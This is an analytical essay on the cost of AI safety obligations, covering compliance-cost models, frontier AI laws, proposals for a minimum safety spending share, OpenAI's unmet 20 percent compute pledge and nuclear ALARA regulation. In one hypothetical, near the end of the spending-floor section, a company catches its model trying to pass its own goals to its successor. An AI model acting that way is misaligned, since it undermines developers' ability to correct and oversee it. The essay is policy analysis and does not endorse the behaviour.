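# Limiting the cost of safety obligations on AI developers

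## What safety obligations cost and how the cost can be limited

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to do safety work and show that they have done it. These laws mostly apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose systems trained with an enormous amount of computing (American state laws generally set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce those risks. A safety framework, also called a frontier AI framework, is the developer's own account of how it judges and handles catastrophic risk. Many of the nine also include incident reporting, and a few make the developer hire an outsider to check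 the work.

Safety obligations cost developers money, and a law can leave the amount open. For example, a statute may require a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities without specifying how many tests are enough, how thorough each must be, or what an outside tester may charge. Legislators and researchers have devised several ways to limit these costs, most of which sacrifice some safety.

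### The kinds of cost

The usual starting point for estimating what a regulation costs is the OECD's guidance for officials (OECD, 2014). Administrative costs come from duties to provide information, such as filing a report or keeping records ready for an inspector. Substantive costs are the other direct costs of complying: staff time, overheads, equipment, materials, outside services, and the initial work of understanding the rule. For an AI developer, publishing a framework is an administrative cost, while running the tests it promised in the framework, or retraining a model that fails them, is a substantive cost.

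The cost of delay is easy to miss because no one bills the developer for it. The *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2023), from Australia's Office of Impact Analysis, treats delay as a separate category of cost, defined as the expenses and lost income from waiting to apply or waiting for approval. A developer that holds back a finished model for a month during an assessment loses a month of sales, even if the assessor's fee is small.

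Environmental review in the United States gives a sense of how much compliance can cost. Federal agencies must write an impact statement before major projects. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 government report that found the average statement took 1,675 days and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. On a large project, the four and a half years are a greater burden than the price of the document.

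Opportunity cost is how much more the money and staff used for compliance would have earned in their best alternative use. The OECD points out that opportunity cost and financing cost are two ways of pricing the same resources, so adding them together counts the cost twice. O'Keefe and Frazier think opportunity cost may exceed direct costs over time, because lost growth compounds. They also include losses to customers, which no firm's compliance budget would record, citing a working paper which found that Europe's privacy regulation drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store.

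From here on, compliance cost means whatever a firm spends or forgoes to meet a rule, including paperwork, changes to the product, and delay. The OECD's definition differs in that it treats opportunity cost separately and includes what the government spends on enforcement.

### The sum

For one firm, the yearly cost of a duty is roughly:

cost per firm = (tasks required × hours per task × price per hour) + cost of delay

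The total cost of a rule is the sum of its costs to every firm it covers. The hourly price of the work is a wage when the firm's own staff do it and a fee when outsiders do, and it can include the computing time a test uses. The OECD tells officials to check the number of firms most carefully, because they are more likely to be badly wrong about that than about the cost to each firm.

Suppose a hypothetical law covers five developers. Each must run 40 safety tests a year, and each test takes 250 hours at $200 an hour, so testing costs each developer $2 million. Each also loses $1 million in sales while it waits for results. The total is $3 million per developer, or $15 million for all five. The table below shows the effect of changing one factor at a time while keeping the earlier changes.

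| What changes | Tests | Hours per test | Price per hour | Delay per firm | Cost per firm | Firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 250 | $200 | $1m | $3m | 5 | $15m |
| The task list lengthens | 60 | 250 | $200 | $1m | $4m | 5 | $20m |
| The standard rises | 60 | 500 | $200 | $1m | $7m | 5 | $35m |
| Scarce specialists charge more | 60 | 500 | $400 | $1m | $13m | 5 | $65m |
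| The wait doubles | 60 | 500 | $400 | $2m | $14m | 5 | $70m |
| Two more firms qualify | 60 | 500 | $400 | $2m | $14m | 7 | $98m |

The effects of the first three changes multiply. If the list grows by half, tests take twice as long and the hourly rate doubles, the testing bill rises sixfold, even though none of these changes looks outrageous alone.

Real laws leave room for each of them. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026 that will require large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. One of the ten is how the developer incorporates the best national and international standards and industry practices. The developer only has to describe this, so the law encourages adoption only indirectly, but the work could take more hours as industry practice gets more demanding, even without a new law.

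Audit prices could rise. The OECD notes that firms tend to buy outside help when they lack the expertise themselves or when a major obligation takes effect at short notice, and AI audits could easily meet both conditions. The EU's voluntary code for frontier developers excuses a company from using an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one, which suggests that the drafters expected a shortage. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* warns that the state's thresholds may also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper and models get bigger.

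### Does the cost keep growing?

The claim being tested is that a duty with no limit on its price or scope produces open-ended cost growth, meaning that compliance costs rise and nothing in the rule stops them. The claim concerns whether costs keep rising rather than how high they are, so it can apply to a cheap duty and not to an expensive one with a fixed cost.

Part of the claim is true by definition, since a rule without a limit contains nothing to stop costs from growing. The disagreement is about whether costs actually rise under such rules, and whether something outside the rules stops them.

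The best reason to expect costs to climb is that assessors want to avoid blame. If an assessor approves a model that later helps somebody carry out a devastating cyberattack, its name will be in every news story and its business may not survive. If it demands ten pointless tests, the developer pays for them and probably nobody outside the company hears about it. Even a competent, honest assessor will therefore ask for one more test whenever it is in doubt, and a regulator faces much the same choice.

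The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write some of this pressure into law. It would license private bodies called independent verification organizations to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea, praised the bill for letting the government revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field." Revocation would penalize verifiers for missing a danger but not for requiring an unnecessary test.

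Vague standards make the problem worse. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois audits would force private parties into "highly subjective determinations." TechNet has an interest in lighter rules, but its point seems right, because an auditor without a clear pass mark cannot safely decide that it has checked enough.

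General figures on the cost of regulation have also risen, but they are weaker evidence than they look. *$160 billion and counting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, puts the cost of complying with Australia's federal rules at A$65 billion in 2013 and A$160 billion now. That is a rise from 4.2 to 5.8 percent of GDP, so a little over half of the increase only kept pace with economic growth. The total also combines new rules with old ones, so it cannot show that any single duty became more expensive, as the claim requires.

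Experience and competition might hold costs down even if nothing in the rule is designed to do so. The OECD treats the cost of getting familiar with a new rule as mostly short-term, and a developer's second framework should be easier to write than its first. Fathom wants several licensed verifiers to compete, which should lower fees if enough of them enter the market, although developers would still have to do the same tasks.

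Automation might reduce the cost more. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, expect AI systems to take over much of the work, including running evaluations, attacking models to find their weaknesses, monitoring for incidents, and filing reports. They don't expect the cost to reach zero, because some work, such as guarding data centers, will still need people. And if a test becomes ten times cheaper, an assessor who fears blame may ask for ten times as many, which would cancel the saving.

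Politics can also limit the cost of safety obligations. CSIS found that the most burdensome state bills failed while modest ones became law, and that legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills in the face of industry opposition. Governments sometimes review existing rules as well. In its *Whole-of-Government Regulatory Reform Agenda*, the Australian Government promises to cut the regulatory burden by A$10.2 billion a year.

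But pushback can delay obligations without reducing the work they require. When the EU amended its AI Act in 2026, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real." Political pressure can also add obligations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is reworking it to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new AI systems.

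So runaway costs are less certain than they would seem from the argument about blame alone. But a developer can't rely on any of these forces when planning, because none of them is written into the rule.

### Eight limits

Drafters who don't want to rely on luck can write a limit into the rule or place one around it. The main kinds act on different parts of the sum:

- A coverage threshold exempts developers below a set level of computing power, revenue or spending, which limits the number of firms.
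- A closed task list names every task and gives nobody the power to add more, which limits the tasks.
- A stopping rule is a test for when a developer may stop doing further safety work, which limits the hours per task and sometimes the number of tasks.
- A spending cap sets the most that a firm must spend, which limits that firm's total (though usually not its delay).
- A price ceiling sets the most that an outside assessor may charge, which limits the price per hour.
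- A regulatory budget caps the total compliance cost that an agency's rules may impose, which limits the sum over all firms.
- A delayed start postpones the duty, which limits how many years of cost firms pay and may lower the price per hour if AI tools get cheaper in the meantime.
- Charging for harm makes developers pay for the damage they cause, through liability or insurance, which replaces the task list with the firm's own judgment of how much precaution is worth buying.

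Limiting one part of the cost doesn't stop the others from growing. If the invented law had capped specialists' rates at $200 an hour, the last row of the table would show, instead of $98 million, $56 million, which is still almost four times the starting figure. This assumes the specialists would keep working at the lower rate.

The effect of a fixed threshold can also change over time. O'Keefe and Frazier note that training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023. Crossing it costs less as computing gets steadily cheaper, so some drafters add a second condition in dollars. A dangerous model might also fall below the threshold, because newer reasoning models have weakened the link between the computing used in training and what a model can do.

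### Which duties are in force

As of early December 2026, frontier developers have binding duties under two main regimes. California's SB 53 took effect in January. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists SB 53's main requirements as a published safety framework, whistleblower protections, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). For the most powerful models, these duties include evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

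Two more states have passed laws that have not yet taken effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law will require disclosure statements and ban false statements about risk from the same day. Its heavier duties, including the country's first annual outside audits, start in January 2028, according to the National Law Review.

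The FRONTIER Act and the frontier measures in Michigan and Massachusetts are still bills. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what a federal law should contain. No American frontier law now in force requires a developer to pay an outside auditor, so evidence about how such a duty affects prices has to come from other industries.

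## Proposals to reserve a third of AI research spending for safety

A government could set a minimum amount that AI developers must spend on safety, rather than list the safety work they must do. Such a rule is called a spending floor, and the minimum is often a share of a larger budget. In October 2023, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) suggested that major technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Its authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and a Nobel laureate, according to Insurance Journal. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

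The researchers thought that safety was badly neglected. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They also argued that training bigger models with more computing power wouldn't solve problems such as getting a model to be honest or understanding how it reaches its answers.

The only reason they give for choosing a third is that it would be comparable to spending on capabilities, meaning research that makes models more powerful. But if the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, safety would get only half as much. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*.

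The paper calls on companies and funders to reserve a third of AI research spending for safety, but it does not ask governments to make this a legal requirement. It does ask them to require incident reports, whistleblower protections and access for outside auditors, among other measures. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and codes and found four duties common to all of them, none of which sets a share of spending for safety.

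*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The share would start at around 5 percent and rise to around 25 percent. In the full version, companies would also have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave 5 percent for capability research. Safety would then get five times as much computing power as capabilities, whereas the 2023 paper asked for safety to get half as much money as capabilities.

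### What a third would cost

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $10 billion. A third is $3.33 billion, which leaves $6.67 billion for capabilities, so each capability dollar carries 50 cents of safety spending. More generally, if safety gets a share *s* of the budget, each capability dollar carries *s* / (1 − *s*) dollars of safety spending. The burden therefore rises faster than the share:

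| Safety share | Safety spending | Capability spending | Safety spending per capability dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5bn | $9.5bn | 5 cents |
| 20% | $2bn | $8bn | 25 cents |
| One third | $3.33bn | $6.67bn | 50 cents |
| One half | $5bn | $5bn | $1 |

The additional safety spending would be less than the required third because developers already do some safety research. A developer that spends $500 million of a $10 billion research budget on safety could meet the requirement by moving another $2.83 billion from capability research. To keep its $9.5 billion of capability research, it would need new money to raise safety spending to $4.75 billion and its total budget to $14.25 billion.

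A model by the economist Li Gan helps to put a size on the delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Applying the one-third rule to this developer's research computing would give it two main options:

- It could keep research at 55 percent of the total and move about 13 points from capabilities to safety. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing it gets, so capability research would run about 14 percent slower.
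- It could leave capability research alone and raise safety to 25 percent. Customers would then lose 20 of their 45 points.

Gan finds that the better choice for customers depends mostly on how much computing they would gain once the developer finished its capability research. If they could use nearly all of it, delay would hurt them more than losing the computing now.

A fixed share makes planning easier for a developer. Its finance department can calculate the bill before the year starts, and an assessor cannot raise it by asking for another test. In the calculation from the previous section, the share sets the firm's minimum total, while the tasks, hours and price can vary. If outside testers double their fees, a developer that spends exactly the minimum still pays $3.33 billion but gets less testing, so the effect of the higher fees falls on the public as reduced safety.

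A requirement to spend at least a third of the research budget on safety does not cap the dollar amount. If the research budget grows from $10 billion to $40 billion, required safety spending grows from $3.33 billion to $13.3 billion, whether or not the extra $10 billion of safety work is useful. This is a fairly mild kind of open-ended cost growth, since the developer causes it by choosing to do more research.

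Spending a third of its AI research budget on safety wouldn't end a developer's obligations, because Bengio and colleagues also want developers to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. A legislature could cap a developer's obligations at that third, but then a company could spend the money badly and still release a dangerous model legally.

The share also doesn't vary with risk. A company that builds weather-forecasting models would have to reserve the same third as one that builds autonomous agents. The fixed share is odd because the paper elsewhere recommends requirements that tighten when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. The Institute for Progress has proposed an approach closer to that recommendation. It would set risk thresholds for automated AI research and give companies incentives to move resources into safety or wider use of AI only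 after they cross one.

AI Futures Project raises a related problem with its own floor, which is that holding research to a constant share of computing gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather gain that time later, when the danger is greater and the models could help with safety research.

### What counts as safety research

A spending floor needs a definition of safety, and the definition in the 2023 paper is broad. It covers honesty, robustness in new situations, understanding how models work, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, assessing risks to society, and defending against misuse. Much of this work is also ordinary product development. Customers want a model that behaves reliably in unfamiliar situations, and developers learn how to improve a model by measuring what it can do.

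A developer could therefore meet the floor by relabelling existing work. Suppose the company with the $10 billion budget spends $500 million on its safety teams and $3 billion on making its models more reliable. If it can count the reliability work as safety, it already spends $3.5 billion and complies without running any new experiments, so the rule has almost no cost or effect.

Tax authorities have struggled with a similar problem for years. The United States gives firms a tax credit for research, and the authorities rejected 20 to 30 percent of the spending that firms claimed each year, according to a National Science Board figure cited in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer 2001). Some of those claims were probably honest mistakes. Deciding whether AI research is about safety should be harder than deciding whether something is research at all.

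AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to distinguish safety research from research that improves models' capabilities, because most research does both and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. It proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from the computing reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work, without judging what kind of work it was.

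The publication requirement is clever, but it has a drawback for safety. Companies won't want to publish experiments run on their secret production code, so they may study something less relevant. The group suggests letting auditors approve some redactions, and starting with a required share small enough that companies could spend it all on capabilities without doing great harm. The auditors would need funding and extensive access to the company.

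### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company voluntarily pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

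The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions, but a later New Yorker investigation reached a similar conclusion. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of that reporting, the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce, even within the company. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a percent or two at first with most of it in the final year. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which left room to count other teams' work toward the promise.

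The phrase "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the computing OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledge had a fixed ceiling, unlike a share of each year's budget. If the company's computing doubled every year and it delivered the pledge in equal yearly parts, it would meet the pledge even as safety's share of the total fell from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

A law could avoid these ambiguities by stating the base, the period and the accounting method, and by setting a penalty. Defining safety would still be a problem. Tech Brew quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." A company that had to meet a quota would have a strong incentive to label its projects safety-adjacent so that they counted toward it.

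### Whether forced spending raises prices

Romer uses a simple equation to explain why more spending may not buy more research. If people are the only input, spending equals the number of researchers times their average wage. When the number of researchers can't rise, all the extra money goes into higher wages for the same amount of work.

Romer was discussing government support for science, and there is evidence that part of this happens there. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) compared American survey data on scientists' wages with changes in federal research spending. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military buildup, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. Goolsbee concluded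 that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they leave out the money that goes to higher wages.

The pattern across professions makes the result more convincing. Postrel (1999) reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that the study, covering 1968 to 1994, found large effects for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise. Firms without federal money also had to pay more for the same people, so the spending crowded out some private research.

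Other studies find smaller effects on pay or more real hiring. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) studied Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004. A 10 percent increase in the share of researchers' wages that the tax scheme covered raised those wages by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes a study of industries in OECD countries and firms in France, which found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research. The study's analysis of wages and jobs suggested that firms had hired more researchers and not just paid them more.

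The effect on pay could be much bigger in AI safety. Raising a developer's safety budget from $500 million to $3.33 billion would multiply it by almost seven, while Goolsbee's military example was an 11 percent increase. Experienced safety researchers are also hard to train quickly. If several developers had to meet the floor in the same year, they would bid against each other for them, and universities, nonprofits and government testing bodies would have to match the new salaries or lose staff.

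The effect on pay may be smaller than Goolsbee's study suggests. Goolsbee studied an increase in total research spending, but a developer can meet a safety floor by moving its own engineers from capability projects. This needn't raise overall demand for engineers, although some of those moved might not be very good at safety research at first. Salaries made up most of the spending Goolsbee studied, while AI developers also spend heavily on computing, and they can move chips between projects more easily than they can train specialists. Higher pay should attract more people over time, as Goolsbee acknowledged, and AI systems that do safety research would add to the supply. I'd expect specialist pay to jump sharply in the first few years if the floor took effect at once, and much less if it rose gradually, as AI Futures Project suggests.

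American health insurance is a closer legal parallel, because the government imposed a spending floor on insurers. Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required them to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims in the individual and small-group markets, and 85 percent in the large-group market. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. The government hoped the rule would lower premiums.

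Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, found that requiring insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on claims mostly raised spending on claims instead of lowering premiums, which hardly changed. They used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had usually been below the minimum with insurers that had already met it, before and after the rule took effect. Claims rose by 7 percent among the low spenders in the individual market and by an imprecisely estimated 2 percent in the group market.

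Cicala and colleagues give an example of this incentive. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims has to refund $1. It had to pay staff to keep claims below $80, for example by bargaining with hospitals, but it doesn't keep the last dollar they saved, so it has no financial reason to push claims that low.

A developer below its safety floor would have the same weak incentive to economize. If it found a way to run a $50 million evaluation for $5 million, it would still have to spend the other $45 million on safety. It might use the money for more evaluations, which would be good, or stop looking for savings and overpay its contractors.

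The insurance study doesn't show which is more likely, because it couldn't establish whether the extra claims came from better coverage or higher prices. It also measured how the low spenders changed relative to other insurers, so it may have missed effects on the whole industry.

Relabelling would probably be a bigger problem in AI than it was in insurance. The American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019) describes insurers' early attempts to reclassify administrative costs as "quality improvements," including a push to count nurses' hotlines. But Cicala and colleagues found that the drop in administrative spending was far too small to explain the rise in claims. Medical claims are hard to fake because they are bills from doctors, hospitals or pharmacies, whereas no outside party bills an AI company for its internal safety research.

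### The case for a floor

Supporters of a floor can accept most of this and still think that having no floor would be worse. Bengio and colleagues argue that until researchers solve the main safety problems, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. A company that voluntarily spends a third of its budget on safety gives its rivals an advantage, but if all of them must spend a third, none loses ground by doing so. OpenAI's pledge fits this argument well, since the company publicly promised resources for safety and then reportedly used them for other things.

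The argument is weaker for competitors the law does not cover. AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That may reduce the disadvantage, but a Chinese developer could still spend its whole research budget on capabilities.

Supporters also say that a ratio is easy to check, but only one part of it, total computing, is fairly easy to measure. Gan cites research showing that inspectors can use chip monitoring to verify rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Neither method can show whether a training run is for safety or capabilities, which is why AI Futures Project relies on publication.

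A simple ratio protects companies from arbitrary treatment. A government that dislikes a particular developer can't easily punish it with a computing share that applies to every developer, but it could pressure the people who judge whether that developer's models are too risky.

AI Futures Project would still prefer a limit on risk if governments could run one well. A company that catches its model trying to pass its own goals to its successor should probably withdraw the model, but a spending share doesn't reward it for doing so. Under a risk limit, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose the cheapest ways to reduce risk. But they would lose the predictability of a fixed share, because a developer above the limit would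 have to keep paying for precautions, or stop work, until the assessors were satisfied.

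## Nuclear power and the duty to keep reducing risk

Nuclear regulators have set limits on risk for decades. In the United States, they also require plant operators to keep reducing radiation doses below the legal limit, as far as they reasonably can. Critics often cite this duty as an example of open-ended cost growth, because "reasonably" has no clear stopping point. They are partly right, since safety rules did make reactors more expensive to build. But many of those rules had little to do with everyday radiation doses, and several other causes raised costs at the same time.

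### As low as reasonably achievable

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, limits a radiation worker to 5 rem a year and a member of the public to 0.1 rem. A rem measures radiation dose, adjusted for how much harm each type of radiation does to the body. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis delivers about 0.77 rem, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), while living within a few miles of a nuclear plant adds about 0.0001 rem a year.

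Below those limits, plants must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable," or ALARA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) gives the legal definition. A plant must make every reasonable effort to keep exposure as far below the limits as practical, considering the state of technology, the cost of improvements compared with their health benefits, and other social factors.

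ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Under this model, halving a dose halves the added risk, but any remaining dose still carries some risk that could be reduced.

What counts as reasonable can expand as technology improves. For example, a new robot that inspects pipes makes it possible to reduce risk in a way that wasn't possible last year. People also pay more for safety as they get richer. The NRC's estimate of what society would pay to prevent one death rose from $3 million in 1995 to $9 million in 2014 dollars, and inflation explains less than a third of the increase.

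The definition of the duty compares the cost of a measure with its health benefit and doesn't mention the operator's profits. A popular version of the argument therefore overstates the duty when it claims that if reactors get cheaper, regulators will demand more protection because operators can afford it, until nuclear power is no cheaper than its competitors.

Fear of enforcement is a better explanation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in its 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, that the test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that plants use any available means to reduce doses. Plants differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a rem of exposure, and most pay well over the NRC's benchmark.

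But the NRC wrote this after the president had ordered it to reconsider ALARA. In 2021 it had rejected petitions to drop the principle, explaining that plants didn't have to reach the lowest possible dose. High spending can also make business sense, because a skilled worker who reaches the dose limit can't keep working in radiation areas.

### How much safety rules added to construction costs

Most of the evidence on nuclear costs concerns building reactors, where ALARA is only one of many safety rules. Others cover concrete quality, equipment testing, and protection against accidents.

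In an influential early study, *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff compared 46 American reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 and found that the cost per kilowatt rose by 142 percent after inflation. Komanoff attributed this to the need to make each reactor safer as the industry grew. If the number of reactors doubles and the public won't accept more accidents in total, each reactor must become twice as safe. This is a plausible cause of regulatory ratcheting, the tendency of safety requirements to accumulate and seldom go away. However, many other things grew along with the industry in the 1970s, so a statistical link between its size and cost can't isolate the effect of regulation.

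In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) split the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 categories and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase.

The government database behind the 72 percent listed many causes, including new safety codes, designs that changed during construction, work that crews had to redo, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Regulation probably contributed to most of these, but the accounts can't show how much, so the 72 percent is not a measure of regulation's share.

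The researchers modeled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise to safety staff, including government inspectors, interfering with work on the site. Roughly another 30 percent came from research and development, which includes redesigning the building. Most of the rest came from crews getting less done for other reasons, such as waiting for tools.

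The true share for safety could be higher. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted some of the productivity lost to stricter quality checks as research and development. The redesigned building also helps cool the reactor without operators in an emergency, which is a safety benefit even if no rule demanded that exact design. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate for a whole reactor.

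### Other causes of the rise

Falling productivity was a large part of the problem. The amount of material that American construction workers installed per hour fell by about 14 percent over the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, but it fell five or six times faster in nuclear construction. The nuclear decline was steepest between 1979 and 1980, just after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Interviews with nuclear construction workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because poor management left them without materials or let crews from different trades get in each other's way.

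Design changes also added to the cost. The containment building became more expensive after 1987, and the largest reason was the new design's thicker steel shell. Cheaper steel and faster installation offset some of the increase.

Interest also raised costs, because a utility borrows for years before it sells any electricity. A delay can therefore cost more than the safety work that caused it. Interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35 percent a decade earlier. That change would have raised the total by 86 percent even if the cost before interest had stayed the same. Regulation caused some of the delay, but not the period's high interest rates.

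Timing made this worse, because a changed requirement is much cheaper to meet on paper than by tearing out finished concrete. About a third of the American fleet was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and the delays and costs of those plants rose sharply afterward.

Many people blame rising costs on the lack of standard designs. Eash-Gates and colleagues checked four reactor designs that American utilities had built repeatedly, and found that costs rose within each one. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways, so this was a weak test of standardization. The researchers cite an earlier study by Berthélemy and Rangel that found standardization reduced costs in the United States and France.

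### Countries where costs rose less

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. They found that costs rose much less in many of these countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. If the duty to keep reducing risk made costs grow without limit, costs should have grown the same way in other countries with similar duties.

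Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study used overnight costs, which leave out interest as if the plant were built in a single night. They also accused the study of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. Leaving out interest matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to buy a reactor, who would have to pay it. It matters less for judging whether safety rules require ever more labor and materials, because overnight costs include both.

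Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found that construction costs in Japan were stable between 1980 and 2011, partly because of supportive national policies. China, Japan and South Korea have also built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, although independently checked cost data from these countries are mostly missing.

The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026) notes that countries around the world have adopted ALARA. The principle alone therefore can't explain why American costs rose so much faster. How a country applies it, and whether the rules change during construction, probably matter more.

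### Three limits on the duty

The NRC's backfit rule limits new requirements for plants that already have a license. Before requiring a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures, the agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety or security and that this gain justifies the cost. Even a cheap change fails this test if its benefit is trivial. For new plants, related rules limit when the agency can reopen a design it has already approved.

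The backfit rule has a large exception. The NRC can always act to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it decides what is adequate. The current rule dates from the 1980s, after utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, so cost figures from the construction boom can't show how well the rule works.

The NRC also puts a price on radiation. It measures the total exposure of a group in person-rem, so ten people who each receive half a rem receive 5 person-rem together. The price of avoiding one person-rem is the value of preventing a death multiplied by the chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer:

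$9.0 million × 0.00058 = about $5,200 (in 2014 dollars)

The first price was much less scientific. In 1975 the agency had studies with values from $10 to $980 and no consensus, so it chose $1,000 as an interim measure. It raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and later to $5,200, but the regulation on designing systems for radioactive waste still uses the original $1,000. A fixed price can weaken a safety rule if nobody updates it, and by 2014 inflation had cut the value of that $1,000 by more than three-quarters.

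Britain uses a stricter test. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable," a phrase the Court of Appeal interpreted in 1949 after a rockfall killed a coal miner named Edwards. Under that test, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove this, whereas the American backfit rule makes the regulator justify the spending. The British safety regulator also doesn't accept a firm's inability to afford a measure as an excuse.

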